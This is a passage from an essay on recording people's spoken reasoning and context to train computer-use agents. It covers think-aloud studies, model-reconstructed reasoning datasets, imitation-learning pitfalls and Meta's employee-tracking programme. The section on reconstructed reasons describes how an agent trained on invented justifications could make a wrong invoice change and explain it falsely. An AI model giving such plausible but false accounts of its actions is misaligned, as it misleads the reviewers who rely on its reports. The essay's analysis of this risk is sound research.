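Until recently, researchers could rarely study more than a few people thinking aloud, because somebody had to transcribe and interpret every recording. Wurgaft and colleagues used software to transcribe the players' speech, then had a language model turn each transcript into a map of the sums the player had tried. Two of the researchers took 8 hours and 15 minutes on average to map 50 attempts. At that pace, all 4,947 would have taken 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mapped them all in under two hours for $74. Its maps matched the researchers' maps somewhat less closely than the researchers' maps matched each other.

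A program reminded players to speak when they fell silent, but in 1,240 of the 6,400 attempts (19%), they still said nothing relevant to the problem. Discarding those attempts could bias a dataset if people tend to go quiet when the work is hardest or when they see the answer at once.

The remaining transcripts do give some evidence of how people solved the problems. Players who mentioned one intermediate goal, such as making 12, found the answer 65% of the time, compared with 53% for those who mentioned none. But this pattern weakened or disappeared when other language models drew the maps. Omissions are harder to interpret. Of the players who failed at problems that needed division, 47% never tried it, as far as the transcripts show. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that these players never considered division, but some may have thought of it and dismissed it without saying so, just as Maria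 silently rejected sending replacement doors.

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,346 think-aloud records from people with 192,000 pieces of reasoning from AI models. The people worked on 30 problems that the models also solved. When people went wrong, their speech became incoherent and they remarked more often on what they did or didn't know, whereas the models' wrong reasoning remained highly coherent. The study did not test whether talking changed people's thinking, but it does suggest that spoken thoughts contain information about how the work is going, and that a collector who keeps only fluent recordings will lose some of it.

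A stricter test is whether people's speech helps predict what they do at another time. For *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (2026), Xie, Jagadish and colleagues recorded 72 people talking through a series of risky choices. A language model wrote small programs to imitate each person's decisions, once from the choices alone and once from the choices and transcripts together. The researchers tested the programs on ten choices that the language model hadn't seen. For 59.7% of the people, the program based on both choices and transcripts fitted the new choices better, and the average improvement was statistically significant.

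For 69.4% of them, the transcripts also led to a different type of program. One type directly compares the values of the two options, while another first combines the gains, losses and probabilities within each option. Several types can produce nearly the same choices, so the transcripts may have revealed which one a person was using. But Xie and colleagues don't report how often the type changes between repeated runs without transcripts, so some of the changes may just be chance variation in what the language model wrote. The better predictions are firmer evidence, although the transcripts didn't improve predictions for about 40% of the people.

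*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected written thoughts on a larger scale. While 1,058 people used chatbots for tasks they chose, they privately typed 10,174 notes on why they had sent a message or what they thought of the reply. In the published example, a user asks for help preparing for a trip, and the notes show that the user was a nervous traveller and found the answer generic. The notes improved predictions of what users would do next by a relative 42%. Leading language models had trouble guessing the content of the notes from the conversation.

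But a note about why someone sent a message is an explanation by Ericsson and Simon's standard. Writing "this is too generic" may also make a user more likely to complain in the next message, and the note would then predict the complaint partly because it helped cause it. Jin and colleagues themselves describe the notes as thoughts people reported, rather than thoughts exactly as they occurred.

### Asking afterwards

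People can't always talk while they work. Ericsson and Simon point out that a doctor who voiced every possible diagnosis would frighten the patient. Similarly, Maria can't wonder aloud whether a customer is exaggerating while she is on the phone with him. The alternative is to ask later, but people quickly forget a lot.

Russo and colleagues asked some of their students to solve each problem silently and recall their thoughts immediately afterwards. They gave the students different reminders: their own answer, the original problem, or the problem with a replay of their eye movements. The table gives the average number of statements per problem for three of the tasks.

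| Task | Talking while working | Recall from the answer | Recall from the problem | Recall from an eye-movement replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental addition | 10.1 | 7.6 | 13.3 | 11.7 |
| Choosing a gamble | 9.7 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 11.5 |
| Visual patterns | 17.7 | 4.6 | 10.3 | 15.0 |

Students who had only their answers as a reminder recalled about a quarter as much about the visual patterns as others had said while solving them, even though a typical pattern took well under a minute. The figure of 13.3 for addition suggests the opposite problem, that students reported too much afterward. Anyone who can see the numbers can work out the steps of an addition, so some students were probably reconstructing their thoughts instead of remembering them. Or the students who talked while adding may have been too busy to say everything.

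Students reported about as much when watching a replay of their eye movements as they did when talking while they worked. This is encouraging for data companies that already record the screen, because they could play the recording back to the worker and pause it at each decision. But reporting more doesn't show that the memories are accurate. The replay instructions also asked students to explain why they had looked where they did, which can lead people to invent reasons, and Russo and colleagues advise treating those explanations sceptically. Students who knew they would have to recall their thoughts afterwards sometimes performed differently, so waiting until the task is over doesn't guarantee normal work either.

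Critical-incident interviews ask about one particular event, often a rare or difficult one that no recording captured. In the 1950s the psychologist John Flanagan described interviewers asking pilots back from combat to recall a time when they felt badly disoriented, and what they had seen, heard or felt that brought it on. Ericsson and Simon prefer questions about particular events to general ones like "How did you do these tasks?", which encourage people to make up a theory. So an interviewer should ask Maria about the last customer who reported damage, not about her approach to complaints. But people remember dramatic cases best, so a collection of incidents will contain too few ordinary ones.

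Leading questions weaken any of these methods. If an interviewer asks Maria whether she checked the £500 limit, she can say yes without remembering anything. If she brings up the limit herself, that is much better evidence that she thought of it.

The builders of expert systems cared more about how much usable knowledge they got from each hour of an expert's time. In the late 1980s Mike Burton, Nigel Shadbolt and their colleagues compared interviews, think-aloud transcripts and sorting tasks on problems such as identifying rocks. In a sorting task, the expert puts cards into piles and says what distinguishes the piles. Thinking aloud generally did worst, because the transcripts took a long time to analyse and yielded relatively few rules. Card sorting did well even though it was very unlike the expert's real work.

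Those experiments are a poor guide to how much effort each method takes now, since software does most of the analysis. They also favoured sorting, because identifying a rock is mostly a matter of putting it into a category. Sorting invoices into piles might show which kinds of complaint Maria treats differently, but it wouldn't show her deciding against replacement doors halfway through a job. Interviews and sorting probably still take less effort for finding general rules, while speech recorded during the work is better for finding the order in which someone considered things.

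### What to ask for

A collector who wants to know how people normally work should tell them to concentrate on the task and say whatever passes through their mind, without explaining it to anyone. Ericsson and Simon recommend a few warm-up problems, because many people, especially students, start explaining as soon as someone is listening. Russo and colleagues prefer thorough training beforehand to repeated prompting during the task. They would also let people work more slowly and accept some silence to keep the work natural. Instructions to a contractor could be as short as: "Keep your mind on the invoice and say what you're thinking. Half-sentences are fine, and there's no hurry."

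Payment and checking need to match the instructions workers are given. If reviewers reward clear, complete sentences, workers will start to explain themselves, or have a chatbot write the transcript. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) found that models imitating students' spoken thoughts were too coherent, wordy and confident. Buyers should therefore be suspicious of a very polished transcript, and anyone who uses a model to tidy up a real one should keep the original.

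Explanations are still worth collecting, preferably after the task and in a separate field, so that a developer can tell what Maria said while working from what she said when asked. Having some people do the same tasks silently would show whether talking affected speed or accuracy. Wurgaft and colleagues had fewer than one silent participant for every ten who talked, and a larger silent group would have given a clearer answer about the four-point difference.

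Speech adds little to the record of some skills, however careful the instructions are. Besides recognition and automated steps, these include movements that depend on touch, which are often over before anyone could describe them. A developer can learn from "Gone stiff" when Tom noticed the resistance, but only a force sensor can record how hard he was turning the screw. Talking can also spoil work that already fills a person's memory, like adding long numbers without paper. If Maria has to do such a sum, it would be better to let her finish it in silence and give her somewhere to write down the steps.

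## Do agents learn better when reasons are added to actions?

Agents usually seem to learn better when their training examples include reasons as well as actions. But a language model wrote nearly all the reasons that researchers have tested, by going through a recording afterwards and inferring what the person might have been thinking. So although the results are decent evidence that written reasoning helps, they only weakly indicate whether it is worth recording what people say while they work.

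### What reasoning added in OpenCUA

Wang and colleagues trained a model on only the screenshots and actions in their AgentNet dataset, and it completed 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld. A model trained with their full recipe, on about the same 27,000 demonstrations, completed 18.5%.

The reasoning may not account for all 14 points, because the recipe included other things, such as several earlier screenshots at each step, exercises in finding buttons, and general text on subjects like mathematics. Smaller experiments give a better idea of what the reasoning contributed. The text for each step had up to three layers: a description of the screen, a thought about what to do, and a short statement of the action.

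| Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Train on longer, more reflective thoughts instead of short ones | 11.5% | 15.3% |
| Train on a mixture of layers instead of always a thought and an action | 13.1% | 18.5% |
| During the test, write a thought before each action | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| During the test, describe the screen as well | 18.5% | 17.6% |

The top row is the best-controlled comparison. Both models trained on 17,000 demonstrations with some reasoning. The longer reasoning included recaps of earlier steps, comparisons of the screen before and after an action, and comments on mistakes. Wang and colleagues suspect the gain came from better error correction.

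The gain was 3.8 percentage points, or about 14 of OSWorld's 369 tasks. If each figure came from a single run, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. The agents' results also varied between attempts. With its random choices turned off, one agent completed 20.1% of the tasks in one attempt but 38.6% at least once in 16 attempts.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rather than the annotators who did the tasks, wrote the longer thoughts. The experiment therefore compares two styles of reconstructed reasoning and provides no evidence about what the annotators were thinking.

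### Reasons against no reasons

In *WebSTAR*, He, Chawla and colleagues (2025) compared agents trained with thoughts to agents trained without any, a comparison missing from the table above. The demonstrations came from an OpenAI agent browsing the web, and another model wrote the thoughts afterwards. The researchers trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and tested both on three sets of web tasks.

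| Model and test | One try, without → with thoughts | Within four tries, without → with thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, WebVoyager | 44.8% → 43.3% | 57.2% → 64.2% |
| Smaller, Mind2Web-Live | 23.0% → 17.0% | 28.4% → 38.6% |
| Smaller, Online-Mind2Web | 22.8% → 17.0% | 27.7% → 29.4% |
| Larger, WebVoyager | 48.6% → 45.7% | 60.6% → 65.8% |
| Larger, Mind2Web-Live | 24.8% → 20.4% | 37.5% → 39.7% |
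| Larger, Online-Mind2Web | 23.2% → 23.8% | 31.3% → 38.1% |

Adding thoughts lowered the success rate on a single try in five of the six comparisons, but in all six it raised the chance of at least one success in four tries. This looks more like greater variety than greater reliability, though He and colleagues interpret it as reliability, on the grounds that a single try is a harsh test when one slip can ruin a long task. Without thoughts, the smaller model gained only about five points on Mind2Web-Live from three extra tries, so it was mostly succeeding or failing on the same tasks each time. With thoughts, it gained more than 21 points. That's useful if something can check the four results and pick the good one, but not when only one result is used, as with the invoice sent to Maria's customer.

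Reconstructed reasoning helped more with models that predict people's behavior. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models to predict what real online shoppers would do next. Adding model-written reasoning made most of the models more accurate, with relative gains of 3.54% to 69.39%.

When reasons help, it isn't clear why. The agent may learn to think before it acts, or the extra text may just teach it more about the task. The third row of the OpenCUA table hints that the extra text matters. An agent that skipped the thought during the test lost only 1.6 points and still did far better than the one trained on actions alone.

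Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this directly in *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (CoT, or chain of thought, is reasoning that a model writes out.) They trained agents to do simulated household tasks, run simple science experiments and call software functions. At various points in training, they had each agent choose its next action twice, once after writing out its reasoning and once immediately.

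Throughout training, the agent chose better actions when it reasoned first. But its choices without reasoning improved just as fast, so the advantage of reasoning stayed about the same. Liu and colleagues also replaced the agent's reasoning with a passage that argued for a different action. The longer an agent had trained, the more often it ignored the passage and did what it would have done anyway. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), from ByteDance, describes how an agent's thoughts on computer tasks got shorter as reinforcement learning went on, possibly because it could already predict the right action.

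Liu and colleagues think that the agent's instructions and history, which are much longer than its reasoning, dominate what it learns. When they left the action out of some training examples and trained on the reasoning alone, agents did better on unfamiliar tasks in most of their tests. So agents do seem to learn something from the reasoning, even if they don't depend on it when they act. This may be why adding reasons can improve an agent even when nobody acted for those reasons.

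### How a model writes someone else's reasons

Claude reconstructs the reasoning in AgentNet by going through each recording one step at a time. At each step it receives the goal, the earlier actions, its own comments on them, the screenshots and the code for the person's next action. A red marker shows where the person clicked, and an enlarged image shows the area around it. Claude writes the description, the thought and the statement of the action, then checks that they match the screen and the code.

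Other projects work in much the same way. *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025) feeds each thought the model writes into its input for the next step, which keeps the thoughts consistent. For *Qwen-CUA*, a filter then removes any reasons that don't fit the screen or the action. *GUI-Libra* (2026) instructs GPT-4.1 to write in the first person and explain why it would take the action "without referring to it". The resulting text reads like someone making a decision, although GPT-4.1 was given the action in advance.

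A model can write reasons for actions that no one thought about. *Learn from Move* (2026) used simple rule-based scripts to generate actions, then had a teacher model add a short reason to each one. A convincing reason in a dataset is therefore no evidence that anyone acted for that reason.

Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025) first used this method for *UI-TARS*, an earlier ByteDance system, but then objected that a writer who knows the action will tend to justify it, so the thought may fit the action "only by coincidence". Similarly, a student with the answer key can produce working that ends in the right number without being able to solve the problem.

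Their remedy was to hide the recorded action. An early version of their agent reads the record up to a given step, then makes several attempts at writing a thought and choosing an action. The researchers keep a thought that led to the action the person took. *MobileIPL* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for agents that operate phones. Its agent reasons in four stages, with several attempts at each. A program scores the final actions by how closely they match the recorded one, and passes the average score back to the earlier stages. Training then favours the reasoning that scored higher.

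This answers the objection about coincidence fairly well, because a thought that survives has at least led one model to the right action, though it might not be what the person thought.

### Why Maria typed 10, according to a model

When Maria changes 12 doors to 10, her instruction is only to correct the invoice and send it. A model asked to explain the change, and able to see the 10, might write, "The customer ordered ten doors, so I need to correct the quantity." A consistency filter would pass this explanation because it fits the screen and the action, even though the customer actually ordered 12.

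Hiding the action doesn't help much. Call the thought t, the recorded action a, and everything in the record up to that point s. If the developer keeps every sampled thought that leads to the recorded action, the survivors follow

P(t | s, a) ∝ P(t | s) × P(a | t, s)

where P(t | s) is how likely the model is to come up with the thought, and P(a | t, s) is how likely the thought is to lead to the action. Neither depends on what was in Maria's head, except through what the record already shows.

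Suppose the developer samples 1,000 thoughts for this step, and only 20 lead to typing 10. In 12 of those, the customer ordered ten doors; in five, the factory sent too few; and in three, two doors arrived damaged. These proportions depend on how probable the model rates each explanation, given invoices in general. The developer will most likely keep a thought about the size of the order. The three thoughts about damage are correct only by luck, because nothing on the screen supports them.

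But if a model has already rewritten Maria's instruction to include the 10, as may well happen in AgentNet, nearly all 1,000 thoughts lead to 10 and give the instruction as the reason. That reason is true, but it includes nothing about when to reduce a bill.

A false reason could do more harm than a missing one. An agent trained on Maria's bare actions might cut a quantity at random, but a reviewer would at least see that the change was unexplained. An agent trained on invented reasons could make the same cut and explain that the customer had ordered ten, which a busy accountant might well believe.

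Most steps are easier to explain than this one. A model can easily work out that Maria clicked "Save" to keep her change, or that she looked at the new total to check it. Many of AgentNet's tasks state everything the agent needs, so reconstruction probably gets the gist of most of them right. But the reconstructed reasons are worded just as confidently when the model can't work out the real ones.

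Hiding the action also helps identify steps the model couldn't have predicted. Only 20 attempts in 1,000 reached Maria's 10, which suggests she knew something the record doesn't contain. Huang and colleagues already sort steps by whether all, some or none of the attempts match the recorded action. When none match, they still train the agent to prefer the recorded action, but without any reasoning. A data company could instead ask the person to explain those steps. Some would turn out to be merely difficult or a matter of taste, but Maria could explain hers in one sentence.

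Reconstructed reasons can also improve if the writer has more information. *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu et al., 2025) turned 39,000 YouTube tutorials into 1.52 million training steps. GPT-5 wrote the thought for each step, and its input included any narration from a minute before the action to a minute after it. If the narrator gave a reason that wasn't visible on screen, that reason could end up in the dataset.

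Training on the narrated videos before the usual demonstrations raised success on OSWorld-Verified from 9.3% to 15.8%. That gain reflects the videos and narration together, so it doesn't show how much the narration contributed. Narrators are also explaining to an audience, which is quite different from thinking aloud.

### Whose reasoning is better to learn from?

People wrote the reasoning in early training sets. According to the survey *Large Language Models for Data Annotation and Synthesis* (2024), this severely limited the amount of reasoning available. After researchers showed in 2022 that models could produce useful reasoning themselves, most developers had models write it.

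Besides costing less, model-written reasons may be easier for models to learn from. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, found that models often learned more from answers written by a language model than from answers written by people, especially on reasoning tasks. They attribute this to familiarity, since a model assigns higher probability to machine-written text even before being trained on it. Model-written reasons also seemed to help more than raters' own when added to preference labels.

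So an agent might learn less from "two cracked, so ten" than from a fluent paragraph about the size of the order, even though only the first is true. As a compromise, a model could rewrite Maria's words in its own style and keep her facts, but it would probably make her sound less doubtful. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* measured coherence by how closely each remark resembled what came just before it, and found that the models' remarks were more coherent than real students'.

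*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) applies reconstruction to ordinary writing. It treats a piece of web text as the condensed result of a longer thought process, and has a model write out what those thoughts might have been. In experiments with mathematical text, a small model scored 25.4% on a standard test when trained with these inferred thoughts, compared with 5.7% when trained on the same amount of raw text. The gain is impressive, but the method ought to work best in mathematics, because the steps missing from a proof usually follow from the steps on the page, and a model can't work out the reason for Maria's 10 that way.

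There is less evidence about people's own reasons. *OPeRA* (2025) recorded 51 people shopping online and occasionally asked them why they had done something. In the filtered version of the dataset, the shoppers gave 207 reasons for 5,856 actions, or about one for every 28.

The researchers then asked four language models to predict each shopper's next action, with and without the reasons given earlier in the session. Removing the reasons made two of the models slightly less accurate and the other two slightly more accurate. Each model's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, or fewer than ten of the 902 actions in the test. Without the reasons, GPT-4.1 was noticeably worse at predicting how a session would end. But there were so few reasons that the models can't have had many to use for most predictions, and the researchers didn't train any of the models on them.

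The risky-choice study by Xie and colleagues is more encouraging, since recorded speech improved predictions of later choices for most people. But each program imitated one person's choices between gambles. An agent has to carry out a task, and may not need to do it the way a particular person would.

### The experiment that is missing

Nobody seems to have published a test that trains the same agent on the same actions, once with recorded speech and once with reconstructed reasoning. The closest evidence is a few sentences about UI-TARS-2, whose developers first tried adding reasoning to actions that had already been recorded. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* calls this pilot "ineffective" because it was nearly impossible to recover what the annotators had been thinking.

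Data collection then switched to having annotators think aloud while a tool they had installed on their own computers recorded them. Some were experts doing complex tasks. Others were novices working through unfamiliar tasks by trial and error and web searches, which produces uncertainty that a skilled demonstration lacks. Software transcribed the speech and matched it to the actions on the screen.

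UI-TARS-2 completed 47.5% of OSWorld, compared with 42.5% for the previous version. But its developers had changed much else about the training, and they give no figures for the pilot and no results from training without the speech. A language model also rewrote the transcripts into "coherent, high-quality reasoning text", and the developers then enriched them further. The finished thoughts are therefore partly reconstructed, and readers can't tell which parts an annotator said. *Qwen-CUA*, published a year later, still relies on reconstructed thoughts and scores far higher, although much of its training was reinforcement learning.

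A proper test would start with one set of demonstrations by people who think aloud, and train the same model on four versions of it.

| Version | Reasons attached to each action |
|---|---|
| Bare actions | None |
| Reconstructed | A model's account, written from the screen and the actions |
| As spoken | The transcript, with its gaps and half-sentences |
| Spoken, then rewritten | The transcript in the style and length of the reconstructed version, with no new facts |

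The important comparison is between the reconstructed version and the rewritten speech. The two would read alike, so any difference in the agents should come from what the people knew. Comparing the raw transcript with the rewritten speech would show how much style matters. Researchers would also need a silent group for comparison.

This looks affordable. At AgentNet's prices, 17,000 demonstrations would cost about $15,000 and the reconstructed reasoning about $10,000 more. Transcribing the speech would add little, since software can do it, as it did for Wurgaft and colleagues. The bigger expense would be training and testing each version enough times. To have a good chance of detecting a difference like the 3.8 points in OpenCUA, researchers would need about 1,300 task attempts per version, or three to four full runs of OSWorld. They would need more if repeated training runs gave different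 results.

The choice of test tasks matters even more. OSWorld's instructions mostly specify what the agent has to do, so all three versions with reasons might score about the same on it. The test should also include tasks like Maria's, where the agent has to find the deciding fact in a message or a call log, or ask someone for it. Researchers could then count how often each agent looks for the fact and how often it makes one up. Recorded speech is most likely to help on these tasks, if people mention where they learned things. An agent couldn't learn what to put on the next invoice from "She said on the phone that two were cracked", but it could learn to check the calls first.

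## Does recording more context help, and what does it cost?

An agent can learn to check a firm's phone calls only if its training data includes some. Context logging means recording what surrounds an action, such as phone calls, open files and earlier messages. This extra context often helps a model predict what people do, but it can also make an agent act worse. The most useful context may also belong to customers and colleagues who never agreed to take part.

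### How far back should a model see?

The easiest context to add is the earlier part of the same recording. In one OpenCUA experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model on 7,000 demonstrations and varied how many recent screenshots it received at each step. Three screenshots worked substantially better than one. Five worked only slightly better than three, slowed the model's learning and added about 3,000 tokens (the units in which a model processes text and images) to its input.

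A single screenshot often can't show whether the last click did anything. If Maria's agent aims for "Save" and misses, the invoice looks the same as before, and the agent needs the earlier screenshot to notice the mistake. Written history helped less. The model did no better with its full thoughts from earlier steps than with a short note of each action, and Wang and colleagues suspect that false details in the thoughts distracted it. The model had learned to write those thoughts from Claude's reconstructions, so the result is weak evidence of how useful a person's own notes would be.

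Three screenshots cover only the last few clicks, so they would miss the call Maria's customer made the day before. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) used much longer logs, with more than 360,000 actions from a month of phone use by 20 people. The model predicts what someone will do next by searching its own notes on that person's past behaviour. Another language model scored the predictions by how closely they resembled what the person did. The system scored 39% higher than models that relied on prompting and 79% higher than models with ordinary fine-tuning.

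Still, only 17% of the predictions came reasonably close to what the person did, rising to 26% among those the model was most confident about. The system was also trained differently from the others it was compared with, so the longer log may not explain the whole improvement. A model might learn from such a log that Maria tends to open an invoice after a customer rings, but not how many doors had cracked, unless the log included what the customer said.

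### When extra information makes a clone worse

More information can lead a model that imitates people to learn the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a driving model trained on video that shows both the road and a dashboard indicator that lights up when the driver brakes. The model learns to brake when the indicator is lit. A model trained with the dashboard hidden has to use the road, and learns to brake for pedestrians.

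An invented example shows why a model might learn to copy the brake indicator. Suppose the camera takes ten frames a second for a minute, and the driver brakes once, for three seconds. In each frame, the indicator shows what the driver was doing one frame earlier. A model that copies the indicator is wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so it predicts 598 of the 600 frames correctly. A model that bases its predictions on pedestrians would probably score lower, because drivers start braking at different distances. But when the copying model drives, the indicator comes on only if the model brakes, and the model brakes only if the indicator is on, so it never brakes.

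The driving model has all the information it needs, but it treats an effect of braking as the cause. The slot-machine learner's fault was different, because it lacked a fact and treated its own choices as evidence about that fact.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated control problems and three Atari games. They gave some clones the expert's previous action as extra input, shown in the games as a number on the screen. These clones scored worse than clones without it. The researchers also cite a driving project in which a model that could see its recent history predicted human driving better than a model that couldn't, but had roughly twice as many collisions when it drove.

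"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" proposes training a policy that can work with any subset of the inputs, then finding out which subset leads to good behaviour. The recordings alone aren't enough to identify that subset, so the developer has to gather more information, either by letting the policy act and scoring the results or by asking the expert about situations where the subsets lead to different actions.

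Office software also has indicators that, like a brake light, show what the user has just done. Suppose Maria's accounting program displays "Unsaved changes" as soon as she alters an invoice. She often makes several changes in a row, so a model trained to imitate her could learn to make changes only when the label is showing, and so never make the first one. AgentNet's builders avoided a similar problem by choosing screenshots from before the pointer reached the button.

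The last action predicts the next one best when actions repeat. A driver who is braking is nearly always still braking a tenth of a second later, whereas Maria rarely clicks the same spot twice. This may be why a few extra screenshots helped OpenCUA, while five extra steps of history made clones of simulated robots worse.

Later research on robots with longer memories found that ignoring the past can also be a problem. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that many diffusion policies, which produce a movement by gradually removing noise from a random one, failed to learn how earlier actions should affect later ones. Torne and colleagues trained the policies to predict their past actions as well as their next ones, so they had to keep track of the past. Across four real and six simulated tasks, the full method tripled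 the performance of policies with long histories.

*MemER* (Sridhar, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses a more selective memory. One model keeps the few past images that seem useful and sends instructions to a second model, which moves the robot. This worked on three real-world tasks that required several minutes of memory. An office agent could use a similar method to keep yesterday's complaint and discard the two hundred screens since.

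A developer therefore can't judge a new input by how well the model predicts recorded actions, since a model that never brakes would score 99.7%. The developer has to let the policy act, both with the input and without it, and compare the results. A collector could keep the dashboard in the film and let developers decide whether to cover it in training. But storing extra context creates privacy risks even if no one trains on it.

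### Correcting the agent while it works

An agent needs to know how to recover from mistakes that an expert never makes, and even a detailed log of the expert's work won't show that. Maria doesn't open the wrong customer's invoice and type half a correction into it, so her recordings don't show how to recover from doing so. On-policy correction fills this gap because she advises the agent or takes over after it has made the mistake.

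The standard procedure is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It works like this:

1. Train a policy on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Let the policy attempt the task, and record the situations it gets into. The expert may share control in the early rounds.
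3. Ask the expert what they would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on everything, and return to step 2.

To see why recoveries matter, suppose a clone makes a mistake at 1% of steps in familiar situations, and gets every step wrong after its first mistake. In a 20-step task, it will get about two steps wrong on average, compared with 0.2 for a policy that recovers immediately. In a 100-step task, the averages are about 37 and 1.

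Ross and colleagues prove a general version. For a policy with error rate ε over T steps, a clone's extra penalty compared with the expert's can grow as fast as εT². DAgger can keep it close to uεT, provided the policy learns to follow the expert's advice with an error rate of ε in the situations it reaches itself. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the penalty if the expert takes over straight afterwards. It is small while an invoice is still a draft, because Maria can retype the number, but much larger once the customer has the invoice.

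"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" tested DAgger, a method that records what the expert would do in the situations the learner reaches, on a kart-racing game. Recording more of the expert's own laps didn't improve a learner trained only to copy them, because the laps were so similar. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the learner no longer fell off the track.

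Answering step 3 can be awkward for a person. A driver would have to turn a steering wheel that does nothing while the car follows the learner's decisions. Many later versions let the person watch and take control when something is about to go wrong. This feels more natural, but people react late, so the recording may include several bad actions before the takeover. A developer who treats everything before the takeover as approved would train the agent to repeat those actions.

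*RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives robot operators more specific instructions. When failure looks likely, the operator first moves the robot back to a familiar position and then demonstrates the part of the task that was going wrong. The policy therefore learns to back up as well as to proceed. On tasks such as hanging a shirt and sealing a container, this approach beat earlier methods with a tenth of the collection time. Most demonstrators would consider backing up a waste of effort, so collectors who want recordings of it have to ask for them.

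The corrector can also be another model. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) had a programming agent start each task and a stronger model take over partway through. Training on these mixed trajectories produced a 13% to 14% relative improvement over training on the stronger model's complete runs. A stronger model can repair code because it has access to the test results and files, but it too would have no information about Maria's phone call.

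### What people correct on the web

Interventions can also bring out preferences that people hadn't thought to mention. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes CowCorpus, a dataset of 400 trajectories in which 20 people each supervised a web agent on 20 tasks. Ten tasks were standard, such as looking up the trade-in value of a video game, and participants chose the other ten themselves. They could pause the agent, do some steps themselves and hand control back. It's hard to know how much of the work people did, because the dataset's totals show them taking about a third of the steps, while the averages per task imply about a sixth.

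People stepped in for three main reasons: the agent had made a mistake or was repeating itself, the page was too difficult for it (because of a captcha or an awkward drop-down menu, for instance), or it was doing something the person didn't want, often because the instructions were incomplete. Someone who asked for toothpaste might not realise that the brand mattered until the agent headed for the wrong one. They might not have mentioned the brand in an interview beforehand, and a demonstration would have shown the right brand but not that the others were unacceptable.

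The dataset also shows that corrections depend heavily on who makes them. Guo and colleagues sorted participants into four groups by how often they stepped in, how much they did, when they did it and whether they gave control back. One group almost never intervened, so the absence of a correction from them is weak evidence that the agent was doing well. Another tended to step in late and finish the task themselves, so the data doesn't show whether the agent could have continued after a small correction. If a developer pools everyone's interventions, the result will reflect people's patience as well as the task.

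Guo and colleagues trained models to predict, before each of the agent's actions, whether the user was about to intervene, so that the agent could ask first. They didn't train an agent to copy the corrections. Training improved the models' predictions by 61% to 63% in relative terms. Users intervened at only about one step in eight, so a model that always predicted no intervention would be right about seven times in eight. The researchers sensibly scored the timing of the predictions as well. In a test with live agents, users rated the ones that could anticipate interventions 36.8% more useful.

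This partly makes up for the lack of examples in Maria's demonstrations of when to stop and ask. If she has interrupted the agent several times just before it sent an invoice, it could learn to check with her at that point. It still wouldn't know what to ask about, and it would learn nothing from invoices whose errors she missed.

### Meta's attempt to log ordinary work

All these experiments used volunteers or paid participants. Meta's Model Capability Initiative (MCI) recorded employees doing their normal jobs, and is the best-documented example of the problems this kind of recording can cause. Much of the public information about it comes from internal documents that Reuters, WIRED and Business Insider obtained.

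Meta announced the programme to its American staff in April 2026. According to Business Standard, the company told them that AI models still struggled with basics such as drop-down menus and keyboard shortcuts. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that when an employee asked about opting out, the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that nobody could on a company laptop. When others worried about personal information in Gmail, Bosworth told them that Gmail was "an approved context" and suggested not checking personal email at work. Meta confirmed the same week that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce.

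Meta justified its employee-tracking programme to staff by talking about menus, but the software collected far more than an agent needs to learn about them. *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* (Ticong, 2026) describes a tool that could draw on more than 200 apps and websites, and could capture emails and direct messages that colleagues abroad sent to American staff. *Meta's AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (Allwork.Space, 2026), which carries a Reuters report, says Meta collected more data than it had first described. The messages may be the most valuable part for a developer who wants to know why people act.

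According to Quartz (2026), Mark Zuckerberg defended the programme at a staff meeting in May, arguing that models improve when trained on recordings of skilled people at work. DIGIT reports that he also told employees that no humans were reviewing the data and that the company stripped out content "as much as is possible".

Meta made concessions in June, letting employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and some apply for an exemption. heise's *After protests* lists grounds including handling sensitive material, a slow home connection and little access to power during field work. Staff had complained that the software used a lot of data and drained their batteries. Meta also said that it would store summaries of people's activity instead of the exact words they typed, and that only a few engineers could see the raw data. This didn't satisfy opponents, and more than 1,800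 employees eventually signed a petition to scrap MCI.

Later that month, Meta found that the access controls had failed. A company vice president said Meta had discovered the problem on 18 June and dealt with it within four hours, but Ticong reports that the first fix didn't hold. On 22 June, staff received a security notice that employee data in 45,000 database tables had been exposed inside the company, according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. The tables included private conversations, performance data, transcriptions and the full text of prompts that people had typed into AI tools. Meta paused the programme that day. It said it had no indication that any employee had accessed the data improperly.

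According to reports in mid-September, MCI was still suspended but not permanently cancelled. Business Standard reported that participation would be optional if the programme resumed. Since Meta hasn't explained how it used the recordings, outsiders can't weigh any improvement in its models against the damage to employees' trust.

### Who can agree to be recorded?

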